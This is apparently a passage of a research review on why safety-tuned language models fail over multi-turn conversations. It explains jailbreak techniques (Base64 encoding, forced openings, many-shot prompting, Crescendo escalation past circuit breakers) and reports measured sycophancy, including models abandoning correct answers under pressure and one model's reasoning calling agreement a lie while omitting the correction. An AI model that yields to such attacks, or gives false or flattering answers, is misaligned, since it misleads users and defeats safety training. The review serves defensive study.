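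Many public safety data sets were never meant for training, so a count of them can mislead. *SafetyPrompts* (Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 144 open text data sets on safety published up to December 2024. Researchers created 112 of them only for testing models, and just six consisted of good example conversations written for training. Older collections remain influential. More than half of the sets published in 2024 reused earlier data, and *Multi-Objective Exploration and Preference Optimization via Mutual Information* (2026) still uses Anthropic's 2022 dialogues to train a helpful assistant, along with another public set, PKU-SafeRLHF, for safety. Outside safety, *InterMT* (2025) describes human preference data for multi-turn dialogue as underexplored.

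### How far single-turn training carries over

Hu and colleagues' results roughly show how much single-turn safety data protects a model in conversation. Before safety training, their small image-and-text model scored 48 out of 100 for safety on single requests and 13 in multi-turn tests. Two methods that train on single-turn data raised the single-request score to about 73, and models trained this way scored about 24 to 27 in multi-turn tests.

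Training on single requests evidently carried over in part to conversations. It raised the safety score by about 25 points on single requests and by 11 to 14 points in conversation, roughly doubling the untrained model's multi-turn score. The trained models still scored about two-thirds lower in conversation than on single requests, but the untrained model lost an even larger share of its score. The two tests use different requests and scoring rules, so the ratio between their results means little.

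Training a model to refuse single harmful requests doesn't always make it more resistant to multi-turn attacks. In *TRACE*, five of seven comparison methods left one Llama model slightly more vulnerable to these attacks than before, although all seven trained it to refuse the same 400 single requests. The 400 preferred replies in the training set included only 222 different refusals, with a median length of 14 words. A model could score well on such data by learning a few short phrases to use after an obviously harmful request.

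### What outsiders know about closed models

The evidence about the leading closed models' training data is mostly indirect. In its 2022 papers, Anthropic reports training research models on multi-turn comparisons. The 2026 system cards from Anthropic and OpenAI, discussed in an earlier section, show that both companies test new models over many turns. It is reasonable to guess that they also train on such conversations, since developers use red teaming to find weaknesses and train against them. But test results can't confirm this, or show how many multi-turn examples a company used, how long they were, or whether the model being trained wrote the earlier replies.

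Developers of open models disclose more about safety training than developers of closed models. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report*, for example, describes safety pairs that each contain one request. That description is good evidence about LLM-jp-4 but only weak evidence about GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2.

A model's behavior can sometimes reveal how it was trained. In 2023, Claude v1.3 refused every harmful request that used one of several popular role-play scripts. It also refused a harmless request in the same scripts, which suggests that Anthropic had trained it to recognize role play rather than harm. Failures are much weaker evidence about training. If a model yields in the tenth turn, its developer may have used no multi-turn data, but it may also have used conversations that were too short, trained on fixed conversation histories that the model no longer reaches, or accepted some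 risk to limit over-refusal. The claim that closed models fail *because* their safety data are single-turn is therefore a hypothesis.

### Competing objectives and mismatched generalization

The idea that safety training covers too little of what a model can do goes back to *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023). The paper proposed two reasons why attacks succeed against safety-tuned models and tested both with single-message attacks on GPT-4 and Claude v1.3.

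The first reason is competing objectives. A model learns to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and an attacker can write a prompt in which these aims conflict. In a real attack that works like the two-token example above, the attacker tells the model to begin its reply with an agreeable phrase. The model follows the instruction because it looks harmless. Refusals rarely follow such an opening in its training text, so the model continues with an answer.

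The second reason is mismatched generalization. Pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model can understand inputs it was never trained to refuse. For example, GPT-4 could read Base64, a code that represents text as a string of letters and digits, and it sometimes answered requests in Base64 that it refused in English.

Wei and colleagues tested these ideas on 32 harmful requests and labeled the replies by hand:

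| Version of the request | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 3% | 0% |
| Agreeable opening required | 22% | 0% |
| Neutral greeting required | 6% | 0% |
| Rules against typical refusal wording | 25% | 16% |
| The same rules reversed | 0% | 0% |
| Base64 | 34% | 38% |
| Several techniques combined | 94% | 81% |

The comparison rows are the most informative. Asking GPT-4 for a neutral greeting instead of an agreeable opening removed most of the effect, so the attack didn't work merely because the prompt was longer or unusual. The numbers are small, though, since 22 percent is seven of 32 requests. The comparisons show that the wording mattered, but they don't show that a conflict between training objectives was the cause. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that they could confirm their explanation only indirectly because the models were closed.

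They also argue that larger models won't solve the problem by themselves, because the conflict between safety and other aims is part of the training objective. In the reinforcement learning formula above, for example, a reward for safe replies competes with a penalty for moving away from the reference model. Greater ability can even make new attacks possible. GPT-3.5 Turbo usually failed to understand the Base64 requests, whereas the more capable GPT-4 could read them and sometimes complied. Newer models resist Crescendo much better than GPT-4o did, but this doesn't contradict the argument, because their developers also changed the training and safeguards.

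Wei and colleagues left several questions open, including attacks over several rounds, but both of their reasons extend naturally to gradual persuasion. Under open pressure, the user's arguments strengthen the competing aim of being helpful. In concealed escalation, the model may understand a long history of acceptable messages well but never have seen one in safety training. A weakness of the two reasons is that they are general enough to explain almost any successful attack after the fact.

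Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024) ran a more controlled test in *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, training small models on an artificial language so that the training data were fully known. Each input combined a task with the thing to perform it on. A task such as "design" is harmless for a bicycle and harmful for a bomb. They imitated mismatched generalization by giving some tasks a synonym that never appeared in safety training, and competing objectives by combining a safe and an unsafe task in one input. In both cases the models processed the attacks much as they processed safe inputs, and similar experiments on Llama models supported the result. This is stronger evidence that gaps in safety data can cause failures, but the inputs were single instructions, not conversations.

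Later work has mostly refined the two ideas. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) reports further support for mismatched generalization from attacks that combine several techniques. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) divides the two ideas into more specific cases and describes the reasons safeguards fail as still not well understood. *TRACE* restates part of mismatched generalization in measurable terms, as low coverage or high transfer slack. Measuring both in an open model, on the same harmful goals at different points in a conversation, would show how much of the gap comes from conversation histories that safety training never covered.

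## How earlier turns change the model's next reply

Safety training covers some conversation histories poorly, but that alone doesn't explain why those histories make a model comply more rather than refuse more. Researchers have two main explanations. The model may take earlier replies as examples of how to behave in the rest of the conversation. Or the earlier turns may change how the model represents the request internally, so that a harmful reply no longer resembles the replies it learned to avoid.

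### Examples in the history

A language model can learn a task from examples in the text it is given, without any change to its parameters. Researchers call this in-context learning. For instance, if a prompt contains several English words with their French translations, the model will translate the next English word even without an instruction to do so.

Many-shot jailbreaking uses this ability to overcome safety tuning. The attacker fills a long prompt with invented exchanges in which an assistant answers harmful questions, then adds one more question. With enough of these examples, or shots, the model continues the pattern and answers it. Anil and colleagues described the attack in 2024 and found that it worked on models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral and Meta.

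Ackerman and Panickssery (2025), in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, repeated the attack on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta. In one version the invented assistant insulted the user, and in another it answered harmful questions. With 100 prompts for each figure and Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the judge, the share of inappropriate replies was:

| Examples before the last question | Insults | Harmful questions |
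|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 5% |
| 4 | 42% | 4% |
| 48 | 96% | 44% |

Four examples had a large effect on insults but none on this set of harmful questions. On two other sets of harmful questions, four examples raised the rate by 5 and 2 points. How quickly a model follows its history therefore depends heavily on the behavior.

### Belief updating

*Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues, 2024) describes this process with Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability given new evidence. In this account, the model starts with a prior probability for each of several ways of continuing a text. Each example in the history then raises the probability of the one most likely to produce that example.

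With only two ways of behaving, safe and unsafe, the law reduces to

odds of unsafe behavior after *n* examples = starting odds × (*P* / *Q*)ᴷⁿ

*P* is the probability of seeing such an example if the behavior is unsafe, and *Q* is the probability if it is safe. *K* measures how much the model learns from each example. The chance that the next reply is harmful is the average of the chances under the safe and unsafe behaviors, weighted by the current probability of each behavior.

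Suppose, hypothetically, that each turn in which a model complies triples the odds that it will comply again. One model starts with odds of 1 to 999, and a more thoroughly safety-tuned model starts with odds a hundred times lower.

| Compliant turns so far | Chance of compliance, starting odds 1 to 999 | Chance of compliance, starting odds 1 to 99,900 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.001% |
| 3 | 2.6% | 0.03% |
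| 5 | 20% | 0.2% |
| 7 | 69% | 2% |
| 9 | 95% | 16% |
| 11 | 99% | 64% |

The first model reaches even odds after about 7 turns and the second after about 11. Because each compliant turn triples the odds, the extra tuning forces the attacker to use only about four more turns, even though it would look like an enormous improvement in a test with direct requests. Weakening the effect of each turn would protect the model more. If a compliant turn raised the odds by half instead of tripling them, the first model would reach even odds only after about 17 turns. If it didn't raise them at all, the model would never reach even odds, however long the conversation.

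So it matters whether safety tuning lowers the starting odds of unsafe behavior or weakens the effect of each example. Arora and colleagues compared Llama 3.1 8B before and after Meta's instruction tuning, on a many-shot test built from harmful requests and on three tests of undesirable personality traits. According to the fitted law, tuning lowered the prior probability of unsafe behavior on all four tests. But with enough examples, the probability of unsafe behavior still rose close to its maximum in both versions of the model.

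They also trained small models on artificial text from five known sources and tuned them to favor one source. Small amounts of fine-tuning mostly changed the prior. With more fine-tuning, the prior shifted abruptly to the favored source, though larger models needed more fine-tuning to reach this point. Direct preference optimization, the method described in the previous section, also changed what the models had learned about each source, and even lowered the probabilities they gave to text from the favored source. Tuning can therefore do more than lower the prior, at least in small models.

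The Bayesian law fits the data well, but so do other formulas. On the artificial text, Arora and colleagues fitted several formulas to the first 5 percent of each curve and used them to predict the rest. The Bayesian law had the smallest average error, 0.049, compared with 0.062 to 0.114 for three formulas not based on Bayesian theory. On seven real models with 1 to 405 billion parameters, all four formulas had average errors between 0.160 and 0.168, and most of the differences were not statistically significant, so Arora and colleagues don't claim to have shown that language models are Bayesian learners.

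The constant tripling in the illustration is also too simple, because later examples raise the odds much less than early ones. If the odds of an insult had been the same for every insult prompt in Ackerman and Panickssery's test, each of the first four examples would have multiplied them by about 2.4, and each of the next 44 by only about 1.08. Part of this slowdown may come from averaging over prompts, since the model gives in first on the prompts where it is most easily influenced.

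### From many examples to gradual persuasion

The law treats the examples in a many-shot prompt as identical and independent, but in a conversation, a persuasive user chooses each message in response to the last reply. Real conversations also contain refusals, which are evidence that the model will refuse again. In the illustration, a refusal that divided the odds by three would cancel one compliant turn. Crescendo avoids this effect by deleting refused messages. The effect could also explain why rewording a refused request up to ten times achieved so little in Li and colleagues' comparison, where the refusals stayed in the history.

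Data from real conversations also fit the idea that a model tends to continue what the history contains. In *Fusion-fission forecasts when AI will shift to undesirable behavior*, Johnson and Huo (May 2026) analyzed 207,443 chatbot replies from a Stanford collection of conversations with 19 people whom chatbots had harmed. They measured how strongly each factor predicted an undesirable reply by its odds ratio, where 1 means no association. The share of undesirable content earlier in the conversation was the strongest predictor, with an odds ratio of 4.7. The ratio was 2.7 for an undesirable user message just before the reply and 1.04 for the length of the conversation.

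This is further evidence that conversation length alone doesn't weaken a model's safeguards. It is weaker evidence that earlier replies cause later ones, because a user who wants a certain kind of answer may keep asking for it throughout a conversation. The people in the collection were also atypical users, and most of what they experienced probably didn't involve a model giving up a refusal.

Imitation of earlier examples can hardly explain concealed escalation by itself. Crescendo often succeeds within ten turns, and its early replies are harmless, so they give the model no unsafe behavior to imitate. In the many-shot test, four openly harmful answers barely affected how the model handled another harmful question, though those examples were on unrelated subjects, which may have made them less effective than a conversation on one subject. A harmless history could also influence the model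 without imitation, by making the whole conversation look harmless.

### Training against many-shot attacks

If a model treats its history as evidence, developers could try to train it to ignore evidence of this kind. Anil and colleagues had little success with that. They found that a model's surprise at a harmful reply, meaning the negative logarithm of the reply's probability, falls with the number of examples *n* roughly as

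surprise = *C* × *n*^(−α)

Fine-tuning raised *C*, the surprise at the start, but left α unchanged. Each further example was as effective as before, so the attacker only needed more of them.

Ackerman and Panickssery got a better result in 2025 by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on about 4,000 examples, including many-shot attacks that ended with a refusal or a polite answer. In half of the attacks, the invented exchanges used the model's real role markers, which show who wrote each message, and the rest used made-up markers. The training data also included ordinary conversations and number puzzles to preserve the model's normal abilities.

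After this training, at most 4 percent of replies to the longest attacks were inappropriate on each of the four test sets. The model's surprise at insults no longer fell as the number of examples grew, and neither did its surprise at harmful answers on two of the three sets of harmful questions. On the third set, it still fell, but more slowly. Ackerman and Panickssery estimate that attacks on that set would start to work again at about 256 examples. That many examples would take some 32,000 tokens, about four times the model's limit in their setup. They attribute their success to the made-up markers in the training data, since training without them didn't generalize.

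The trained model refused fewer harmless requests that looked harmful, and it still learned a new task from examples as well as before. In long, ordinary conversations, however, the judges more often preferred the original model's replies. On real user chats, Claude 3.5 Sonnet preferred the original in 53 percent of comparisons and the trained model in 22 percent.

So tuning can change how strongly a model follows its history, at least in one small model with a short context. Ackerman and Panickssery didn't test gradual persuasion, so their result doesn't show that the same training would stop it. Their attacks are long lists of openly harmful exchanges, a pattern that a model can learn to recognize, whereas a conversation that escalates in small steps doesn't show that pattern until late, if at all.

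They also tested a simpler defense, in which the company running a model strips role markers from whatever the user types, so an attacker has to invent substitutes. This alone cut inappropriate answers to the harmful questions to 1 percent or less, although the original model still insulted the user in response to more than half of the insult prompts. The defense can't work against gradual persuasion, because the model wrote the earlier replies itself and their role markers are genuine.

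### Circuit breakers

Circuit breakers are a defense that acts on a model's internal activity. Zou and colleagues introduced them in 2024. For each token, a model computes long lists of numbers, or vectors, that represent the text so far, and harmful text tends to produce different vectors from harmless text. The training keeps a frozen copy of the original model and penalizes the new model when its vectors for harmful text point the same way as the original's:

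penalty = max(0, cos(*h*₀, *h*))

Here *h*₀ is the original model's vector, *h* is the new model's vector for the same text, and cos is the cosine of the angle between them. The penalty disappears once the two vectors are at right angles. A second part of the training keeps the vectors for harmless text unchanged. If the new model starts to write something harmful, its vectors no longer lead to a useful answer, and it refuses or produces nonsense.

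Zou and colleagues reported that circuit breakers lowered the success of single-turn attacks that the model had not met in training to 3.8 percent on average. Bullwinkel and colleagues then ran automated Crescendo attacks on Llama 3 8B with and without the defense. They allowed up to ten turns and ten deleted messages per attempt, with 20 attempts for each of ten harmful goals. The table shows the success rates for five goals and for all ten together:

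| Goal | Original model | With circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions for a homemade firebomb | 55.6% | 7.1% |
| Blog post promoting self-harm | 68.8% | 38.5% |
| Instructions for an illegal drug | 23.5% | 23.1% |
| Phishing email | 83.3% | 75.0% |
| Instructions for an illegal firearm conversion | 52.9% | 62.5% |
| All ten goals | 64.2% | 54.2% |

The 3.8 and 54.2 percent figures come from different attacks, goals and judges, so the difference between them doesn't measure the added effect of conversation. The table gives a better comparison. It shows that circuit breakers reduced successful Crescendo attacks by about one sixth.

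The results for single goals are uncertain. Some attempts evidently weren't counted, since 7.1 percent of 20 is not a whole number, and the automatic judges' ratings of success didn't always match the researchers'. Still, a defense trained on single exchanges helped much less against Crescendo than one would expect from its single-turn results.

### The same reply after more history

To find out why, Bullwinkel and colleagues studied five successful conversations they had written by hand. Their main finding, described earlier, was that the model's activity over the final, harmful reply looked more like its activity over harmless examples when the full conversation came first. They also varied how much of the conversation the model could read.

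In each of five conversations, the researchers kept the final reply the same and varied how much of the preceding conversation the model read, starting with only the last user message and adding earlier turns until it read everything. At each length, a classifier trained on 2,400 harmful and 2,400 harmless single exchanges labeled every token of the reply. The share of tokens labeled harmful tended to fall as the history grew, and in four of the conversations it dropped sharply as soon as the researchers added one earlier turn. The pattern was similar in the original model and in the one with circuit breakers.

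This suggests how Crescendo gets past the defense. Circuit breakers act when the model's activity resembles its activity on harmful training examples. If each message looks harmless given the previous ones, the activity stays in the harmless region even while the model writes something it would refuse if asked directly.

However, Bullwinkel and colleagues trained the classifier only on single exchanges, so it may misjudge long conversations. They acknowledge that they can't tell how closely it matches how the model itself represents harm. They also measured the activity without altering it. A stronger test would be to push the activity back towards the harmful region mid-conversation and check whether the model then refuses.

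### Whether it matters who wrote the earlier replies

Commitment raised compliance more than any other persuasion principle tested in Meincke and colleagues' study, which suggests that a model may also comply to stay consistent with its earlier replies. If so, its compliance should depend on whether it wrote those replies itself.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested this by pasting the whole conversation, including the model's earlier replies, into a single user message, so the model had no markers showing that it had written any of the text. The share of the final reply labeled harmful was nearly the same as in the real conversation, and the pasted version generally still got the model to comply. This makes it less plausible that commitment, meaning the model's effort to stay consistent with its own past replies, explains the compliance, since the same text works about as well inside the user's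 message. The method isn't a practical attack, because the attacker would have to write the model's earlier replies.

The pasted version consists of one message and one reply, like the classifier's training examples, and the classifier still labeled the final reply harmless. So the multi-turn format can't explain that label, though the length of the text still could.

The many-shot results seem to conflict with this, because removing the genuine role markers made those attacks much weaker on the harmful questions, in a model from the same family. The two kinds of attack probably depend on different things. A many-shot prompt works by showing how the assistant behaves, so the model has to recognize which parts the assistant wrote. Ackerman and Panickssery suspect that their small model failed to understand the made-up markers. In Crescendo, the earlier text supplies a subject, a setting and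 material to build on, which stay the same whoever wrote them.

In another test, Bullwinkel and colleagues kept the user's messages but hid the model's earlier replies when processing the final reply. In some conversations, a larger share of the final reply was then labeled harmful, so the earlier replies had helped make it look harmless. In others, the share changed little, which suggests that the user's wording was mainly responsible for this effect. When the researchers replaced the whole history with a direct request for the harmful goal, the share labeled harmful rose considerably in every case.

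These tests support the idea that the content of the history matters more than the exchange of turns. *One-Shot is Enough* also supports this, because its conversations worked at least as well after researchers merged them into single prompts. The tests also suggest a simpler explanation for Meincke and colleagues' commitment result, in which the earlier answer was scripted. The model may have complied because the history contained a full answer to a similar question, which it could continue, rather than because of commitment.

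This conclusion comes from five conversations, one attack and two versions of one 8-billion-parameter model from 2024. Developers train models to treat text differently depending on its role, and a newer model with more of this training might distinguish its own earlier replies more sharply from other text.

### The tipping formula

Neil Johnson and Frank Yingjie Huo, two physicists at George Washington University, have tried to calculate when a model's output will turn from desirable to undesirable. They posted a first version of their formula in April 2025, in *Jekyll-and-Hyde Tipping Point in an AI's Behavior*. The journal *Patterns* published a later version on October 8, 2026, which drew wide coverage, including Live Science's *Simple math can predict when AI is about to go rogue*.

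Johnson and Huo give the derivation in a February 2026 preprint, *Competition for attention predicts good-to-bad tipping in AI*. It starts from attention, the operation that sets how much each earlier piece of text influences the next one. They reduce the whole model to a single attention unit and treat each sentence as one vector. A is the vector for the prompt, B for a desirable reply and D for an undesirable one. The dot product of two vectors, written A·B for A and B, is large when the vectors are long and point the same way.

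The unit takes the dot product of the latest sentence with every sentence in the conversation, then averages the sentences, giving each a weight that grows exponentially with its dot product. The next sentence is B or D, whichever has the larger dot product with that average. At the start, the conversation contains only A, so the average is A, and the first output is the undesirable D if A·D is larger than A·B.

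Otherwise the model produces B, which joins the conversation and changes the average. After *n* sentences of type B, the prompt still pulls towards B with a strength of (A·B − A·D) × exp(A·B). The earlier replies pull towards D with a strength of *n* × (B·D − B·B) × exp(B·B). The output tips when the second quantity overtakes the first, which happens after

*n*\* = [(A·B − A·D) × exp(A·B)] / [(B·D − B·B) × exp(B·B)]

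desirable sentences, rounded up. (The full formula also divides the exponents by a constant that depends on the model.)

Delayed tipping requires B·D to be larger than B·B, where B is the vector for a desirable sentence and D is the vector for an undesirable one. This requires D to be longer than B. If B·D is not larger than B·B, desirable sentences reinforce one another and the output never tips.

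When the conversation contains several earlier sentences, the numerator is a sum with one term for each. The preprint illustrates this with invented two-number vectors, A = (0.4, −0.3), B = (0.8, 0) and D = (0.9, 0.5). With the constant set to 1, a conversation that contains A twice tips after two desirable sentences. It tips after one if it also contains two sentences with the vector (0.2, 0.2), which lean towards D, and after four if those two sentences instead have the vector (−0.2, −0.2), which lean away from D. Material that looks unrelated to the final question can therefore hasten or delay tipping.

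### How well the tests support the formula

In the February preprint, Johnson and Huo asked six models with 124 to 410 million parameters whether the Earth is flat, whether vaccines are dangerous and whether it is fun to hurt people. They used a question about the capital of France as a control. They estimated B and D from six sample phrases each, and predicted whether undesirable output would appear immediately or after a delay.

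The formula was right in 16 of 18 cases. Most of the models tipped immediately, so always predicting immediate tipping would have been right in 13. Guessing with that success rate would get 16 or more right about 9 percent of the time, so the formula's advantage is at best suggestive. The May preprint added a 12-billion-parameter model and reported 19 of 21 correct, or 18 of 19 without two borderline cases. Europa Press' *Una sencilla fórmula matemática predice cuándo los chatbots de IA se descontrolarán* (2026) gives the same 18 of 19, on seven models, for the published paper.

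The predicted and measured tipping agree partly because one of the two measurements uses the same comparison of dot products as the prediction. For the other, independent measurement, Claude classified every sentence the six smaller models wrote, and human labels agreed with its classifications. But the undesirable category included off-topic and garbled sentences as well as harmful ones, and small, old models such as GPT-2 produce many off-topic and garbled sentences.

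These tests also don't directly test refusals, because the three model families they used, GPT-2, Pythia and OPT, never had safety tuning. For modern chatbots, Johnson and Huo rely on outside studies, such as one in which 53 percent of 1,200 ChatGPT replies to risky prompts contained harmful content. They argue that the pattern of failures matches the formula, but they can't calculate a closed model's vectors, and many other explanations would fit the same pattern.

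The effect of question order received the most attention. The researchers asked the same questions about vaccines, hurting people and self-harm in two different orders. According to Europa Press, one order always led to an undesirable answer and the other always led to an acceptable one. The simplified formula can't produce this difference directly, because a sum is the same in any order. An order effect could arise because the model answers the first question differently, and that answer then becomes part of the history. It could also come from the way models encode the position of each word, which is left out of both the simplified formula and the simple version of the theory in a July 2026 follow-up, *Many-body Tipping Dynamics of ChatGPT-like AIs*.

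Johnson and Huo accept that safety tuning could move B and D far enough apart to prevent tipping for particular subjects. But they argue that tuning can't remove the competition, which is part of how attention works, and that a new subject or a hostile prompt could bring tipping back. This is plausible, but a developer can't learn from it how easily a persistent user could find such a prompt.

The formula's known errors are a more practical obstacle. The dot products wrongly indicated undesirable output in two cases, both involving negation, as in "The Earth is not flat," which shares nearly all its words with the false claim. Refusals often have the same form, since a model that declines to explain something dangerous usually names it. The formula could therefore mistake a refusal for compliance.

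## Pressure that contains no harmful request

In most of the experiments described so far, the user wants something the model should refuse, such as instructions for making a drug. A user can also press a model for many turns without asking for anything prohibited, for example by insisting that a wrong answer is right or repeatedly asking whether a supposed discovery is real. If the model gives in, it agrees with something false.

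Safety tuning barely applies to such a conversation. Its examples pair harmful requests with refusals, but "Are you sure? I've always heard the opposite" isn't a harmful request, and refusing to answer it would be over-refusal. The model should keep answering and, if its first answer was correct, stand by it. In *TRACE*'s terms, coverage is close to zero because almost nothing in the conversation matches a safety example.

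### Sycophancy

Researchers call a model sycophantic when it tailors its replies to the user's stated beliefs or preferences at the expense of the truth. Capitulation, the form that most resembles yielding to open pressure, occurs when the model abandons a correct answer after the user objects.

Preference training can teach a model to agree with users, because people tend to rate replies that agree with them more highly. If the preferred reply in a training pair agrees with the user and the rejected reply corrects them, the same formula that trains a model to refuse harmful requests will also train it to agree. *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* cites theoretical work showing that such training amplifies agreement whenever the learned reward favors agreeing over correcting.

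OpenAI released an update of this kind in April 2025 and then withdrew it. The update made GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time, according to an explanation quoted in Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*. Ratings of individual replies don't measure how many agreeable replies affect a person over time.

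### How many objections it takes

In a *Scientific Reports* study, a University of Arizona team tested seven models in long conversations. It measured whether a model reaffirmed misinformation after repeated false statements, whether it changed its answers in response to increasingly argumentative messages, and whether it corrected an error when given a second chance.

University of Arizona News' *Study: Generative AI succumbs to conversational misinformed pressure and argument* (September 2026) reports that, of seven models, GPT-3.5 was the most likely to reaffirm misinformation and Claude 3.5 Sonnet the least. All seven were easier to mislead on obscure topics. Some alternated between accepting and rejecting the same false statement, which the team calls reverberation. For these models, a score based only on the last reply would depend on when the conversation stopped.

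DeepSeek-R1 ranked as the most persuadable model, but mostly because it gave sarcastic answers that the researchers couldn't interpret reliably. Its ranking is therefore weak evidence that arguments changed its answers. Developers have since replaced all seven models with newer ones.

*SPINE* tested newer models and counted the turns. A second model, Claude Sonnet 5, played a user who sincerely believed something false, such as that stoplights detect cars by weight. It wrote one new argument per turn in response to the target's last reply, for up to 25 turns including the opening question. A judge recorded a collapse only if the target asserted the false claim as generally true in its own voice, and the conversation then ended. These are the results on 100 false beliefs:

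| Model | No correction in first answer | Collapsed by turn 5 | By turn 10 | By turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6% | 51% | 93% | 97% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8% | 50% | 76% | 92% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3% | 42% | 62% | 74% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 2% | 25% | 45% | 65% |

The later columns include the items that the model got wrong at the start. Gemini and DeepSeek had given up half of the items after four objections. Claude reached that point within nine objections and GPT-5.6 Terra within fourteen. The gap has a direct counterpart here, the share of wrong answers under pressure minus the share when the user simply asks. For Claude it is

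74 − 3 = 71 percentage points.

Some of this may be judging error. A human annotator agreed with the judge on 86 percent of a sample of replies about false beliefs. A single verdict of collapse ends the conversation, so even rare mistakes add up. If the judge wrongly recorded a collapse in 1 percent of replies, it would do so at least once in about 22 percent (1 − 0.99²⁵) of 25-reply conversations with a model that never gave in. The judge was Claude Sonnet 5, so it assessed its own replies in one row of the table. Neither problem could explain rates above 90 percent.

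Ignorance doesn't explain most collapses either. Three of these four models show written reasoning on at least some turns. That reasoning still contained the correct fact when the model collapsed in 83 percent of cases for Gemini and DeepSeek and 50 percent for Claude. In one conversation about stoplights, DeepSeek wrote in its reasoning that agreeing would be a lie and that it would add a correction, but it left the correction out of its reply. Written reasoning doesn't always reflect what determines a reply, but it shows that the fact was available.

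SPINE also ran 100 conversations per model in which the user pushed a stereotype instead of a factual error. By turn 25, 20 percent of these had collapsed for GPT-5.6 Terra, 21 percent for Claude, 55 percent for DeepSeek and 62 percent for Gemini. SPINE attributes the lower rates to training, because developers penalize models for endorsing stereotypes but have no comparable objective for sticking to a fact when a user persists. This fits the idea that safety tuning protects only against the behaviors it targets. However, the judge counted discriminatory advice as a collapse only if the model also endorsed the stereotype, so a reply that advised a traveler to act as if everyone in a country were out to get him counted as resistance.

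### Why another test found almost no capitulation

*Beyond the Sycophancy Score* seems to contradict these results. Eight models with reasoning switched off answered a question and then received three prewritten objections. On established facts, the models ended up adopting the user's wrong answer in only 1.3 percent of conversations. Both studies tested Claude Sonnet 5. It adopted the wrong answer on common facts in at most about 4 percent of conversations in this study, but collapsed on 42 percent of SPINE's items after four objections.

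The way the user argued accounts for part of the difference. When SPINE replaced the adaptive user with a fixed script, DeepSeek V4 Pro's collapse rate at turn 5 fell from 50 to 20 percent. The questions probably account for much of the rest, since SPINE's have a false belief built into them, while the other study asked plain questions about science and civics whose answers a model can recall in one step.

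*Beyond the Sycophancy Score* shows how much this matters by varying how hard the user's claim is to check. In logic puzzles, the researchers computed the smallest number of clues that together rule out the wrong answer. The table gives the share of conversations in which models ended up adopting the user's position:

| What the user pressed | Adopted |
|---|---|
| A wrong answer to an established fact | 1.3% |
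| A wrong puzzle answer that one clue rules out | 6.4% |
| A wrong puzzle answer that takes 4 to 16 clues to rule out | 29.7% |
| An exact value for something nobody has measured | 8.0% |
| One side of a contested policy | 13.1% |
| A personal choice | 77.0% |

The last three rows have no answer the model could check, so any resistance has to come from its training. Developers train models to be truthful and politically neutral, and models adopted the user's claim fairly rarely where doing so would break one of those rules. No such rule covers personal choices. Models differed greatly on policy, where Grok 4.3 endorsed the user's side in 0.4 percent of conversations and DeepSeek V4 Flash in 51.4 percent. Agreeing with a personal choice isn't necessarily an error, so the 77 percent measures how readily models go along with a user rather than how often they are wrong.

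The two studies' results on emotional appeals also differ. In SPINE, the model's position weakened on 44 percent of the turns with an emotional appeal, compared with 20 to 26 percent for other tactics. But the simulated user chose its own tactics and may have turned to emotion when the model was already wavering. *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* tested wording more cleanly by putting different openings before identical objections. Emotional openings led to 13.2 percent adoption, compared with 15.0 percent for plain repetition, so the emotional wording added nothing, at least in a short scripted exchange.

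Pressure over several turns can produce less sycophancy than pressure in a single turn. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) tested five models that process images as well as text, and measured how often their written reasoning gave way to the user. For Grok 4.2 with reasoning, the average rate was 37.1 percent in a single turn and 10.9 percent over several turns. For Mistral Small 4, the rate fell only from 61.4 to 56.7 percent. Appeals to authority worked better than social pressure in a single turn, but social pressure worked better over several turns. A ranking of tactics based on single messages may therefore not hold in conversation.

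### When a model should change its answer

A model that never changes its answer would do very well in *SPINE* and *Beyond the Sycophancy Score*, because the user in both is always wrong or, on open questions, always asking for an endorsement. But it would be a poor assistant, because users often catch real mistakes and a model needs to accept good corrections as well as resist bad ones.

Bayes' theorem separates the two. Let *R* be the chance that a user would send a given message if the model's answer were right, and *W* the chance if it were wrong. Then

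odds that the answer is right, after the message = odds before × *R* / *W*

Suppose a model is 90 percent sure of an answer (odds of 9 to 1), and users object three times as often to wrong answers as to right ones. After one objection the odds are 3 to 1, or 75 percent, so the model should be less confident but keep its answer. If the user then repeats that he is certain, the odds should barely change, because a mistaken user would insist almost as often as a correct one. A counterexample that the model can check may change them a lot. A model capitulates when it changes its answer because of the number or tone of the messages rather than the evidence in them.

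By this standard, some of what researchers call sycophancy is a reasonable response to ignorance. *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* separates flips, in which a model gives up an answer it can work out, from deference, in which it follows the user on a problem it can't solve. On the harder puzzles, models adopted the user's wrong answer in 3.5 percent of conversations when they could reliably solve the puzzle and 35.5 percent when they couldn't. A model that can't solve a puzzle has little reason to trust its own answer over the user's, although it should say that it is unsure.

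More reasoning removed most of this deference by enabling the models to solve the puzzles. At maximum reasoning effort, adoption on the harder puzzles fell from 19.2 percent to zero for Claude Sonnet 5 and from 12.5 percent to zero for GPT-5.6 Luna. More reasoning helped less with personal choices, where there was nothing to verify. GPT-5.6 Luna endorsed about 90 percent of them at either setting, while Claude's rate fell from 44 to 25 percent.

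The Arizona team also tested whether models correct their errors when given a second chance, and GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 did so every time. That result is hard to interpret alone, since a model that changed every answer on request would also abandon all its wrong ones. A useful evaluation would report both how often a model abandons right answers and how often it abandons wrong ones.

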